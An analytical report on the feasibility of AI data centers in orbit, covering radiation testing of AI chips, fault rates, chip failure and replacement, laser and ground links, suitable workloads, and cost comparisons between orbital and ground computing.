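A single particle can also cause a fault immediately. It may flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1, or freeze a processor until it restarts. In the worst case, called latchup, the particle opens an unintended path for current, which can burn out the chip unless a protective circuit cuts the power quickly.

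### Google's proton test

In the most useful public test, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google placed a Trillium TPU, one of the company's AI chips, in a beam of 67 MeV protons at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran at full power during the test, running a complete AI model as well as programs that stressed its memory and arithmetic units.

A chip in a low sun-synchronous orbit is expected to receive about 150 rad a year behind 10 mm of aluminum, or 750 rad over five years. In testing, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor were the first part to behave irregularly, starting at 2,000 rad, 2.7 times the five-year dose. The other tests kept running correctly, and one chip reached 15,000 rad, 20 times the five-year dose, without a permanent failure. Forethought also cites a NASA test in which Nvidia GPUs survived 6,000 rad.

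The memory's radiation margin depends on its shielding. Turyshev estimates that behind only a few millimeters of aluminum, the five-year dose in a 600 km dawn-dusk orbit would be about 5,000 rad. That is well above the dose at which Google's memory began to show irregularities.

Thick shielding is cheap but heavy. Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so a box around a standard rack, with roughly 9 square meters of surface, would weigh about 240 kg. Launching it at $250 per kilogram would cost $60,000, while the computers inside an AI1 would cost about $3 million at Forethought's prices. But 240 kg is more than a tenth of what an AI1 appears to weigh, and its published weight already leaves little mass for the computers.

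A smaller computer would need less shielding. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that on December 1 Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computer that it redesigned for space with SpaceX. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it fits 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the normal size. If that means a third of the volume, the shielding would weigh about half as much.

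Altitude matters even more. Forethought estimates that trapped protons increase about tenfold for every 300 km of altitude, and that the yearly dose at 800 km is 1,000 to 2,000 rad, even behind 10 mm of aluminum. Half of the satellites in SpaceX's March layout would fly between 946 and 1,002 km. Extending Forethought's rule to that height gives about 4,000 rad a year, or 20,000 over five years, more than Google's chip received. Turyshev's figures rise less steeply but are also far above 2,000 rad. Google's encouraging result therefore applies to the lower orbits. In the higher ones, SpaceX would need thicker shielding, tougher memory or more frequent replacement.

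The test also used only protons. Cosmic rays include heavier nuclei, which deposit far more charge in a single hit and are more likely to cause latchup. Testing for that requires a beam of heavy ions. According to *A European high-capacity 100 MeV-per-nucleon heavy-ion facility for electronics irradiation* (2026), a design report for a proposed facility at CERN, demand for beam time far exceeds supply and the gap is growing.

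### Errors, restarts and lost computing time

Google also measured how often the beam caused temporary faults. The table scales Google's results to a satellite with 72 AI chips and 36 host processors, at the expected dose of 150 rad a year. Nvidia's chips may be more or less sensitive than the ones Google tested.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | Faults per year, each chip or host | Faults per year, whole satellite |
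|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rad | 8.8 | 635 |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.4 | 245 |
| Crash of the host's processor or memory | 450 or 400 rad | 0.7 | 25 |

Radiation flips many more bits than this, but error-correcting memory repairs most of them. The usual code stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5 percent extra memory. It can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two.

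Forethought expects such codes to leave 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per GPU per year, far below the 3.4 implied by Google's test. But it also cites Google's result as one error per 10 million inferences, which conflicts with that estimate because it amounts to about three errors a year at one inference per second. The test beam may have inflated the error rate. Even at its lowest intensity, it delivered a year's dose in 75 minutes, so separate flips had more chance to accumulate in the same group of bits before the memory corrected them.

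Even at Google's error rate, a satellite running inference would lose little time. If each of the 270 detected errors and crashes a year stopped the whole satellite for five minutes, it would lose 23 hours, or 0.3 percent of the year.

Training is harder because one fault can interrupt a job on many chips. Operators regularly save a copy of the work, called a checkpoint, and return to it after a fault. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat. In Turyshev's model, the best interval between checkpoints is the square root of twice the saving time divided by the fault rate. For a job that uses all 72 chips and takes a minute to save, that is about an hour. Saving, repeated work and five-minute restarts would together take up 3.5 percent of the computing time. A job spread over 1,000 such satellites would have a fault every two minutes, so the next fault would arrive before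 a five-minute restart finished. The job would need much better error correction or a way to keep running when some chips stop working.

Checkpoints do not help with wrong results that nobody notices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate one such error per 3 million inferences. They consider this rate probably acceptable for inference but say the effect on training needs further study.

A particle can also change one of the stored numbers that make up an AI model, and the model may then keep giving wrong answers until the operator reloads it. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports both crashes and silent errors in a small AI processor irradiated with no added protection. All nine faults began when the beam covered the memory and other circuits on the board as well as the main chip. None began when the beam was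 narrowed to the main chip, so testing only the AI chip can miss many faults.

Manufacturers sell radiation-hardened chips, and Starlink satellites use some. But *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for AI because they are expensive, slower than ordinary chips and several generations behind. It is more practical to use hardened chips to control the satellite and ordinary ones for the AI. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends adding protections such as regular memory checks, checkpoints, checks that outputs make sense, and duplicate runs of critical calculations. Running everything twice would double the number of chips needed, so operators would have to limit duplication to the few calculations that justify it.

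A severe solar storm could temporarily overwhelm error correction on many satellites at once. Forethought expects the most extreme storms only once every 150 to 500 years.

### What chips in orbit have shown

Starcloud-1's main purpose was to test whether an H100 could run reliably in space, according to Data Center Frontier. Starcloud says the satellite trained a small language model and, in December 2025, ran a version of Google's Gemini. The company's chief executive, Philip Johnston, said in 2026 that it now had "an enormous amount of telemetry" on the chip (ISS Tracker's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*).

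But one chip provides almost no evidence of how often such chips fail. If 9 percent of chips failed each year, a single chip would have a 91 percent chance of surviving its first year. If 30 percent failed, it would still have a 70 percent chance. One satellite with 72 GPUs would be far more informative, since it would lose six or seven in a year at the lower rate and about 22 at the higher one. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reported that SpaceX plans to use Kyber Galaxy in its Starmind satellites, and Nvidia expects a launch in 2027.

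### Why a dead chip costs more in orbit

GPUs often fail on the ground too. Forethought estimates a failure rate of about 9 percent a year, based on a cluster of 16,384 H100s at Meta that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Counting all 419 failures would give an annual rate of 17 percent, so the estimate presumably includes only failures of the GPUs and their memory.

If 9 percent of the working chips fail each year, 62 of every 100 still work after five years. On the ground, the owner buys 38 replacements and puts them in the same racks. In orbit, the owner also has to launch new panels, radiators and satellite frames for those 38 chips, because the old ones are attached to dead chips. Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the computing hardware.

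This is a reasonable approximation, but the right figure depends on the operator's goal. The operator would need about 25 percent more capacity at the start to match the average output of a fully repaired data center over five years, and 60 percent more to still have full capacity on the last day.

By Forethought's figures, the extra hardware accounts for about $2.6 billion of the $35 billion cost of a gigawatt in orbit if launch costs $100 per kilogram, and about $6.2 billion of $48.2 billion at $250 per kilogram. That 7 to 13 percent of the total could decide a close cost comparison with data centers on the ground, but it wouldn't rule out orbit by itself.

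Forethought probably counts part of this loss twice. It assumes 52 percent more solar panels than the new chips need, because the panels lose 34 percent of their output over five years. But 38 percent of the chips fail over the same period, so the output of panels sized for the new chips would fall at about the same rate as the demand for power. Leaving out the extra panels would save about 6 kg per kilowatt. Forethought mentions this overlap but has not modeled it.

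The failure rate is much less certain. Chips in orbit avoid dust and humidity, but they must survive launch vibration, latchup and, in some orbits, thousands of changes in temperature. At a failure rate of 20 percent a year, 67 of the original 100 chips would fail within five years, and Forethought's 38 percent surcharge would become 67 percent.

### Disposable satellites or robotic repair

The simplest response is to accept the losses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching more chips than needed, and Forethought expects operators to launch replacement satellites as the old ones decline, which Starlink already does.

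Turyshev's August paper examines the alternative, a cluster that robots can repair. Its 1 MW example has ten active satellites of 100 kW each and one in reserve. The computers are in 200 removable cartridges of 5 kW each, and Turyshev assumes that 12 percent of the cartridges fail each year. Robots would make about 70 unplanned repairs a year, 24 of them to computing cartridges. Most of their work would be the 323 to 349 planned replacements of aging or outdated parts.

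Servicing adds 5 to 10 kg per kilowatt for latches, valves, robots and spare parts, plus the weight of the reserve satellite. Deliveries from Earth would add at least 5.3 tonnes per megawatt each year. The table compares a serviced cluster with disposable satellites that last five years and need Forethought's 38 percent extra for failed chips. For the serviced cluster, it uses Turyshev's lightest case, 49 tonnes, and a structure that lasts 10 to 15 years.

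| Launch mass per MW per year | Original hardware, spread over its life | Replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable, 40 kg per kW | 8.0 t | 3.0 t | 11.0 t |
| Serviced, Turyshev's lightest case | 3.3–4.9 t | 5.3 t | 8.6–10.2 t |
| Disposable, SpaceX's 14–18 kg per kW | 2.9–3.6 t | 1.1–1.4 t | 3.9–4.9 t |

At 40 kg per kilowatt, servicing saves at most about a fifth of the launch mass. If SpaceX's satellites are as light as it says, discarding and replacing them would take less than half as much mass as maintaining Turyshev's cluster. Servicing makes more sense for heavy, long-lived structures than for something like AI1.

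A reserve satellite in orbit can still shorten interruptions by taking over within a day if a failed satellite's replacement needs 180 days to arrive from Earth. Robots could also replace a cartridge without discarding the panels and radiators around it.

But no robot has come close to doing this work at the required rate. Ground controllers have used Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, to replace batteries and cameras, and commercial spacecraft have docked with old satellites to extend their lives. Turyshev's cluster needs about 400 operations per megawatt every year. Even if robots completed 99.9 percent of them, a gigawatt would still have 400 jobs a year that needed outside help. By Turyshev's ratios, SpaceX's full 120 GW would need roughly 27,000 to 40,000 robots, not counting spares or travel time between widely spaced satellites.

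### How fast the chips become obsolete

AI chips lose much of their value before they wear out. Forethought expects new chips to deliver five to ten times as much computing per watt every few years, so it assumes a satellite has a useful life of at most five years.

According to Turyshev's May paper, if 10 percent of satellites fail each year, computing over five years costs 1.27 times as much as with no failures. If the surviving satellites also lose 20 percent of their value each year compared with new hardware, the factor rises to 1.93.

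Chips on the ground become obsolete too, and the same formula gives a factor of 1.58 for a ground data center with perfect repair. Accounting for obsolescence therefore reduces orbit's disadvantage from 27 percent to 22 percent. Repair matters a little less because many of the failed chips would already have been worth much less.

A ground operator can replace outdated chips and keep using the building's power supply and cooling, but the owner of a disposable satellite has to replace those as well. Chips for orbit may also be out of date by the time they launch. Nvidia's Vera Rubin was in full production for ground customers in July 2026, while Starcloud hopes to fly a space version in late 2028, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*. At Turyshev's rate of 20 percent a year, the chip would lose over a third of its relative value during that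 delay of more than two years, before it did any work. SpaceX would lose less if it flies Kyber Galaxy in 2027, but to keep that advantage it would need an equally short delay for each new generation.

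## Moving data, and which work suits orbit

Chips in orbit have to exchange data with each other and with users on the ground. The speed of those links largely determines which jobs an orbital data center can do.

### Two kinds of link

Lasers carry data between satellites. Starlink had more than 5,000 laser terminals by March 2024, each sending 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and working more than 99 percent of the time, according to *Achieving ⪆99% link uptime* (2024). Starcloud plans to put two smaller SpaceX terminals on each of its satellites. These terminals carry up to 25 Gbit/s over distances of up to 4,000 km, according to Converge Digest's *Starcloud Taps SpaceX Starlink Laser Links for Orbital Data Centers*.

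Data also has to travel between orbit and the ground, by radio or laser. SpaceX intends to use Starlink for this, which is one reason Musk considers AI1 easier to design than a Starlink satellite. According to Quartz (2026), he said AI1 needs "some laser links" but not Starlink's complicated antennas.

Both kinds of link are far slower than the cables in a ground data center. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers*, one block of a modern data center's network carries about 200,000 gigabits per second, and a large site has dozens of blocks. They put existing links between satellites and the ground at tens to hundreds of gigabits per second.

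### Why training needs faster links than inference

In the usual way of training a large model, each rack holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of the text to calculate how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The racks then average their results, and none can start the next step until the averaging is finished.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of similar computing power, flying a few hundred meters apart in a flat or cubic grid. Each group trains a trillion-parameter model on a million tokens per step. By the paper's figures, each step takes about 3 milliseconds of computing, after which about 12 terabytes (TB) must cross from one half of the network to the other.

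| | Ground | Orbit, flat grid | Orbit, cubic grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per rack or satellite | 72 of 800 Gbit/s | 4 of 100 Gbit/s | 6 of 100 Gbit/s |
| Capacity between the two halves | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Time to move 12 TB | 0.4 ms | 5.3 s | 1.2 s |

The chips in orbit would spend more than 99 percent of their time waiting. This is a crude model, and a million tokens is a small step for so many chips. But even with steps ten times as large, the computing would take only 30 milliseconds, and the wait would still be more than a second.

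If the satellites averaged their results only once every 100 steps, the wait in the cubic grid would fall to about 12 milliseconds per step. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention research into methods that need less communication. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

In a second paper, *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) give another reason to train on the ground, which is that sending the training data to orbit would take too much of the scarce ground link. This is a weak objection for text. Fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 60 TB, which a link averaging 13 Gbit/s could upload in about ten hours. The real obstacle for text models is the links between the satellites. The objection is stronger for video, since a collection a thousand times as large would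 take more than a year to upload.

Most inference avoids that obstacle because a single rack can answer a request. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* therefore describes inference in orbit as promising if each satellite handles its own stream of requests. Training the largest models cost-effectively in orbit looks unlikely even within ten years.

Companies often split inference across several racks to use their chips more efficiently. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far apart satellites could be if they split inference in two common ways.

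In the first, one satellite processes the user's prompt and another generates the answer. The first must send the second the intermediate results from processing the prompt, called the KV cache, which come to 3 to 13 gigabytes for prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. This happens only once per request, so distance adds little delay, just 3.3 milliseconds for 1,000 km. Link speed matters much more. At 100 Gbit/s, the transfer takes up 24 to 31 percent of the time before the user sees the first word of the answer. At 800 Gbit/s, it takes up 4 to 6 percent, about the same as on the ground.

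The second method divides the model across satellites, so data must go back and forth between them at nearly every layer for every token. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, a distance of 100 km adds 63 milliseconds per token and limits each user to about 16 tokens a second. Generating 100 tokens a second with little delay requires satellites within about 1 to 3 km of each other, even with 800 Gbit/s links.

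SpaceX's sun-synchronous satellites would be about 4 km apart. They could easily use the first method, but with the second, the distance alone would add 2.5 milliseconds to each token Qwen3 generates. At 100 tokens a second, that would slow the model noticeably, but not prohibitively.

### Google's clusters

Google proposes flying the satellites very close together. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites with a 1 km radius at an altitude of 650 km. Neighbors would be roughly 100 to 200 m apart.

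The short distance between satellites lets the lasers carry data much faster. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the power that reaches the receiver to a quarter. At 5,000 km, a 5-watt beam is at least 190 m wide, and a 10 cm telescope collects less than two millionths of a watt. The fast equipment used in ground data centers needs more than a hundred times that power. It sends many colors of light down one fiber, each carrying its own data. With 24 colors at 400 Gbit/s each, a single beam between nearby satellites could carry 9.6 Tbit/s. At a few hundred meters, 16 separate small beams could also fit in the area of one telescope.

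Google estimates that each link between satellites needs about 10 Tbit/s. In the laboratory, its researchers sent 800 Gbit/s each way across a short gap of open air, using off-the-shelf parts. This is eight times the speed of a Starlink laser but less than a tenth of the target, and the test did not involve moving spacecraft. The remaining steps look like ordinary engineering. The researchers calculate that the required pointing accuracy is well within what commercial laser terminals already achieve over thousands of kilometers.

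The satellites would stay together without constant thrust because each would follow a slightly different orbit with the same period. The cluster would change shape twice per orbit and return to its starting arrangement. The Earth's equatorial bulge disturbs this pattern slightly. For a satellite 1 km from the center, a small adjustment to the cluster's shape would reduce the needed correction to less than 3 meters per second per year. Flying so close together increases the risk of collision.

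Even so, one cluster would be too small to train a leading model. If each satellite had AI1's 120 kW, 81 of them would provide just under 10 MW, while the largest training runs already use tens of megawatts. A flat cluster of 8,000 satellites with the same spacing would have a radius of about 10 km. With 10 Tbit/s links, moving the 12 TB in the training example would take 12 to 53 milliseconds instead of seconds. Training would then be possible but still inefficient.

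Faster lasers would help SpaceX's layout less. If each satellite in a ring of 11,131 were linked only to its two neighbors, all traffic between the two halves of the ring would have to pass through two links.

Gaalema and colleagues avoid lasers between chips. Copper cables about half a meter long, each carrying 800 Gbit/s, would connect the panels of their 2.2 km satellite.

### What clouds and ground stations do to the average

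A satellite could also send data straight to the ground by laser. NASA's TBIRD experiment reached 200 Gbit/s in 2023, but only while the satellite was in view of a ground station under a clear sky.

Turyshev estimates the average data rate of a 100 Gbit/s laser link. The satellite can see a station 20 percent of the time, and about 30 percent of the capacity is lost to error correction, fading and finding the signal again. If the sky over the station is clear half the time, the average is 7 Gbit/s. Four stations with unrelated weather raise it to 13.1 Gbit/s, because at least one usually has a clear sky. Eight stations raise it only to 13.9 Gbit/s.

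These averages assume that a station is always free when a satellite needs it. If ten satellites share one station's laser, each gets a tenth of the time.

Relaying data through Starlink solves much of this problem. A data center satellite nearly always has a Starlink satellite within reach, and Starlink's radio signals pass through clouds. But the data centers would then share Starlink's radio capacity with its internet customers.

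### Delay to the user

Latency, one of the problems IEEE Spectrum listed in July, is minor for most uses. Troch and colleagues calculate that a signal sent through a network like Starlink takes about 5 milliseconds to reach a data center in a 650 km dawn-dusk orbit and return, if the user is directly below the orbit. Where it is noon or midnight, the orbit is up to a quarter of the way around the world, and the round trip takes about 80 milliseconds. Relaying through a geostationary satellite, 35,786 km up, would take about 520 milliseconds. Real networks add time for routing and queues. Starlink gives its typical latency as around 25 milliseconds.

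Someone chatting with an AI model would hardly notice an 80-millisecond delay before the answer starts, and the words that follow would arrive at the usual speed. The delay matters more for AI agents that use tools on Earth, such as a company's database. A task with 100 tool calls made one after another would take 8 seconds longer. Operators could avoid some of this delay by running the most common tools in orbit too.

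### Bits per joule

Turyshev compares jobs by their communication intensity:

Γ = D / E

D is the number of bits sent between orbit and the ground, in both directions, and E is the energy in joules that the computers use. The ground link limits Γ to the link's average speed divided by the average power the computers use. For a 100 kW satellite that is busy 80 percent of the time, with its own 200 Gbit/s laser and four ground stations, the limit is 328,000 bits per joule. For a 1 MW satellite with the same laser, it is a tenth of that.

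Turyshev gives no figures for particular AI services, but a rough comparison of text and video is possible. The text example assumes a 1,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer, at 32 bits per token, and uses Gaalema and colleagues' figure of 0.213 joules per answer token. The video example assumes a satellite with 72 GPUs and 120 kW of power that analyzes video from security cameras on Earth. Each camera sends 5 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and each GPU runs a simple detection program on 100 cameras.

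| Job | Data | Energy | Bits per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one text question | 64,000 bits | 213 J | 300 |
| Process one second of video from one camera | 5 million bits | 16.7 J | 300,000 |

The video job needs about 1,000 times as much communication for the same energy. A satellite answering text questions at full power would exchange 36 Mbit/s with the ground, about as much as a home internet connection. The same satellite processing video would need 36 Gbit/s. A 200 Gbit/s laser averages 26 Gbit/s with four stations, so it could carry the text traffic of about 700 such satellites, but that is too little for even one satellite processing video.

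The text figure leaves out the extra data that networks add to each message. Even if that increased the traffic tenfold, text would use only about 1 percent of the ceiling. The video figure depends mostly on how much computing each image gets. A model that needed a whole GPU for each camera would use 3,000 bits per joule, which the link could easily carry.

### Three classes of work

Turyshev finds two of three classes of orbital computing credible early on: processing data that satellites have already gathered, and computing inside a communications network. The third, general computing for users on Earth, has to meet much harder conditions.

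Processing satellite data in space is the strongest early case for orbital computing because it reduces the traffic to the ground. A high-resolution imaging satellite can produce 1 to 2 TB of pictures a day, according to *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its 220 Mbit/s radio link would need 10 to 20 hours to send them all, far longer than the satellite spends over its ground stations. A computer on board can discard cloudy pictures and send only the useful parts of the rest, or just report that it has found a wildfire. Satellites already use AI to detect clouds, analyze their own condition and plan their work, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space*. Computing in orbit also doesn't have to be as cheap as computing on the ground, because without it the operator may lose the data or receive it too late.

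But this market is small. At 300,000 bits per joule, as in the video example, processing 1 to 2 TB of pictures a day takes only about 300 to 600 watts, so one AI1 could serve 200 to 400 imaging satellites. Even if all of the roughly 14,500 active satellites took that many pictures and used a model 100 times as demanding, they would need less than 1 GW in total. That is enough work to support a start-up like Starcloud, but not enough to justify a million satellites.

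The second class puts computers on satellites that already relay data or provide internet access. These computers could route traffic, store popular files close to users or look for signs of a cyberattack. The communications business has already paid for the satellite's frame, pointing system and ground stations, so revenue from computing has to cover only the added costs. That advantage disappears if the computers need so much power or send so much data that the operator has to add antennas or ground stations. Wang and colleagues also expect orbital computing to start on board individual satellites, then spread to communications networks and only later reach data center scale. They rely partly on Turyshev's cost figures, so their agreement is not fully independent.

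SpaceX and Google mainly have in mind general computing for users on Earth. Being in orbit adds little value to this work, so the satellites have to compete directly with data centers on the ground. Turyshev expects only a narrow set of jobs to suit orbit, such as large simulations and offline video rendering, which need a lot of computing but little data and no quick reply. Interactive services that depend on users or stored data on Earth are poor candidates, in Turyshev's view, because they need both high data rates and short delays.

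That is too pessimistic about chatbots. They are interactive, but by Turyshev's own measure they need very little data, and their users can tolerate the delay from low orbit. A coding agent that repeatedly fetches large files from Earth would fit less well. For ordinary text inference, the ground link is not a serious obstacle. Making the satellites cheap enough to compete with data centers on Earth is harder.

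## What computing in orbit would cost

In January, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. At 2026 launch costs, running AI in orbit would cost roughly three times as much as running it on the ground. The cost of building the satellites could matter as much as the cost of launching them, which most critics blame for the expense.

### The most a satellite can cost

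An AI company needs much the same chips in orbit as on the ground, so Turyshev leaves them out and compares only what surrounds them. Orbit can compete if

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

L is the launch cost per kilogram, and B is the cost per kilogram of building and testing the satellite. Placing one kilowatt of computing power in orbit costs m(L + B), where m is the mass per kilowatt. C_link is the cost of the connection to the ground, and C_ops is the cost of operations, including insurance and disposal. C_ground is what a company pays on Earth for the building, power equipment and cooling. These last three are in dollars per kilowatt.

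Turyshev puts the ground cost, C_ground, at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, based on industry cost guides. If an orbital system weighs 40 kg per kilowatt and its links and operations cost nothing, launch and construction together can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match the ground cost. SpaceX's public price per kilogram for a dedicated Falcon 9 flight is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit, and it does not include the cost of the satellite.

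*The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) is a readable account of this result, but its title is misleading because the obstacle is cost. Turyshev describes orbital data centers as "technically feasible" in the conclusion of the original analysis.

The top of Turyshev's range seems to favor orbit too much. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that infrastructure costs $12,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt for a grid-connected site and $15,000 to $20,000 for a site with its own power plant. That leaves $300 to $500 per kilogram. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives a much higher figure of about $28,000 to $43,000 per kilowatt for everything except computing hardware. But it attributes only 35 to 40 percent of construction costs to that hardware, while the title of the Epoch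 AI analysis it cites as its source attributes 60 percent of the total cost of ownership to servers.

Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links and operations lowers the allowance by another $25 per kilogram. If a relay network charged one cent per gigabyte, data traffic for a satellite answering text questions at 300 bits per joule would cost only about $47 per kilowatt over five years. For the video example from the previous section, at 300,000 bits per joule, it would cost $47,000 per kilowatt, more than the most expensive ground facility in Turyshev's range.

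### Six scenarios for one gigawatt

Forethought's five-year totals include the chips, at $25.6 billion in every case.

| Scenario | Total | Everything except computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid connection | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, solar with batteries alone | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
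| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

At a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, which Forethought expects once each Starship flies about ten times, an orbital data center would cost $2.6 billion (7 percent) less than a grid-connected one. The chips cost $25.6 billion and last five years, so every six months they sit idle wastes $2.6 billion. The saving would disappear if satellite assembly and launch kept the chips out of use for six months longer than installation on the ground.

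The two cheaper orbital scenarios assume lighter servers and better radiators as well as cheaper launch. Radiators make up 13 percent of the satellite's mass in Forethought's $250 scenario and 8 percent in its $100 scenario, which implies about 44 and 35 kg per kilowatt. With the lighter satellites, the $250 scenario would total $42.3 billion instead of $48.2 billion. Cheaper launch therefore accounts for only a little over half of the cost difference between the two scenarios.

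None of the six scenarios uses today's launch cost. At $1,500 per kilogram, the heavier satellites would cost about $124 billion per gigawatt, 3.3 times as much as the grid-connected site.

### Why the two studies sound so different

Turyshev concludes that general computing in orbit can compete only under narrow conditions, while Forethought found it "more viable than we expected". But Forethought's $100 scenario easily meets Turyshev's condition. Launch and construction would cost about $6,800 per kilowatt, or $9,400 with the allowance for failed chips, and both figures are below the bottom of Turyshev's range for the ground.

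The studies' mass estimates are similar, with Forethought's near the low end of Turyshev's range. For launch, Turyshev uses the price a Falcon 9 customer pays today, while Forethought uses what launching a reusable Starship might cost SpaceX in a few years. Forethought's figure is more relevant to a constellation that SpaceX would launch itself in the 2030s.

Turyshev and Forethought also treat the ground alternative differently. Turyshev's basic condition compares purchase prices, so a building that can house several generations of chips counts the same as a satellite that lasts five years. Forethought spreads the cost of ground infrastructure over 20 years and charges a quarter of it to each five-year period. At $12 to $15 million per megawatt, that quarter is $3 to $3.75 billion per gigawatt. Writing the building off in five years would add $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt to the cost on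 the ground, enough to change the result of a close comparison. Forethought's method is fairer because an owner can put new chips in an old building. It also makes orbit compare less favorably, so Forethought's optimism about orbit does not come from assuming that the ground alternative is expensive.

Much of it comes from the cost of building satellites. Turyshev gives a maximum for launch and construction combined, but no separate estimate of B. In Forethought's $250 and $100 scenarios, subtracting launch and the allowance for failed chips leaves about $120 and $95 per kilogram launched, respectively. This has to cover panels, radiators, frame, thrusters, lasers, assembly and testing, but not the computers.

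SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026 imply a far higher cost. Its example satellite, with 30.5 kW of power and 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, costs $3.1 million excluding the computing hardware, and $1.6 million of that is for launch. At SemiAnalysis's Falcon 9 price of $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, the satellite would weigh 0.9 to 1.1 tonnes. The remaining $1.5 million works out to $1,300 to $1,700 per kilogram, more than ten times Forethought's figure.

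Mass production should lower that a great deal, but nobody has shown that it can reach $100. *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* identifies satellite manufacturing as the largest cost and finds that orbital computing starts to make economic sense if powerful satellites cost about half as much to make as today's Starlinks.

*The $200/kg Threshold* uses a reference design that weighs 41.4 tonnes per megawatt and allows $8 million per megawatt for building the spacecraft, or $193 per kilogram. It puts the cost of a typical ground facility at $10 to $14 million per megawatt, so matching that cost leaves only $2 to $6 million for launch. Launch would therefore have to cost about $50 to $150 per kilogram, the same range the paper gives for competing widely with data centers on Earth.

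### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from Forethought's $100 scenario, with 35 kg per kilowatt and a construction cost of $95 per kilogram, and changes one assumption in each row. The ground scenarios cost $36.8 to $42.5 billion.

| Change | Five-year cost of 1 GW in orbit |
|---|---|
| None | $35.0 billion |
| Launch costs $250 per kg | $42.3 billion |
| Launch costs $1,500 per kg, as today | $103 billion |
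| Construction costs $190 per kg | $39.6 billion |
| Construction costs $1,500 per kg, as SemiAnalysis's figures imply | $103 billion |
| Satellites weigh 59 kg per kW, Turyshev's upper figure | $41.5 billion |
| Satellites weigh 18 kg per kW, the heavier reading of SpaceX's ratio | $30.4 billion |
| 20 percent of chips fail each year, not 9 percent | $44 billion |
| Satellites last three years, not five | $57 billion |
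| Chips do 10 percent less useful work than on the ground | $38.9 billion |

Launch and construction costs both scale with the satellite's mass, so cutting either by a dollar per kilogram saves the same amount. To match the grid-connected site, the two together can cost no more than about $250 per kilogram. If construction alone costs more than that, orbit stays more expensive even if Starship makes launches free.

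Lower mass reduces both costs, which is why SpaceX's published ratio matters so much. Musk has given an even more optimistic figure of 100 kW per ton, or 10 kg per kilowatt. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* uses that figure to estimate a launch cost of only $2 billion per gigawatt at $200 per kilogram. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the launch would cost $8 billion. But a lighter satellite may cost more per kilogram to build, since thin panels and carbon-fiber radiators are harder to make than heavy ones. The 18 kg row does not include this possible increase.

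The last three rows show how much depends on keeping expensive chips working. If 20 percent fail each year, the operator has to launch more panels and radiators and buy 29 more chips for every 100 bought by a ground competitor whose chips fail at 9 percent. Those extra chips cost about $7 billion, much more than the extra panels and radiators. A three-year satellite life is costly because chips that still work are lost with the satellite. If chips in orbit did 7 percent less useful work than chips on the ground, because of eclipses, restarts or a lack of suitable jobs, the saving in the $100 scenario would disappear.

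Launch cost is the largest obstacle today. If Starship removes it, the cost of computing in orbit will depend mainly on how much the satellites cost to build and how long they and their chips keep working. SpaceX has a lot of experience building satellites cheaply, but nobody has yet kept large numbers of AI chips running in orbit for as long as five years.

### Other estimates, and who made them

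SemiAnalysis also estimates that, with 2026 technology, using one GPU for an hour costs $8.64 in orbit and $2.37 on the ground, a ratio of 3.6. Allowing for radiation and for GPUs that nobody can repair raises these costs to $10.91 and $2.49, a ratio of 4.4. Nishball and colleagues include the cost of financing and assume that ground facilities last 15 years and satellites five. In their main scenario, computing in orbit could be only about 30 percent more expensive than on the ground by the early 2030s, but they assume large improvements in launch, radiators and solar panels.

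The consulting firm BCG estimates that computing in orbit currently costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground. Over 20 years, a megawatt would cost $660 to $750 million in orbit and $230 to $300 million on Earth. Launch accounts for about a fifth of the orbital cost, so even with free launches, orbit would be about twice as expensive. GPUs account for roughly half, or $330 to $375 million, which is more than the entire cost on the ground. BCG must therefore be assuming that an operator in orbit buys many more GPUs than one on Earth, probably because it starts from a satellite failure rate of 30 percent.

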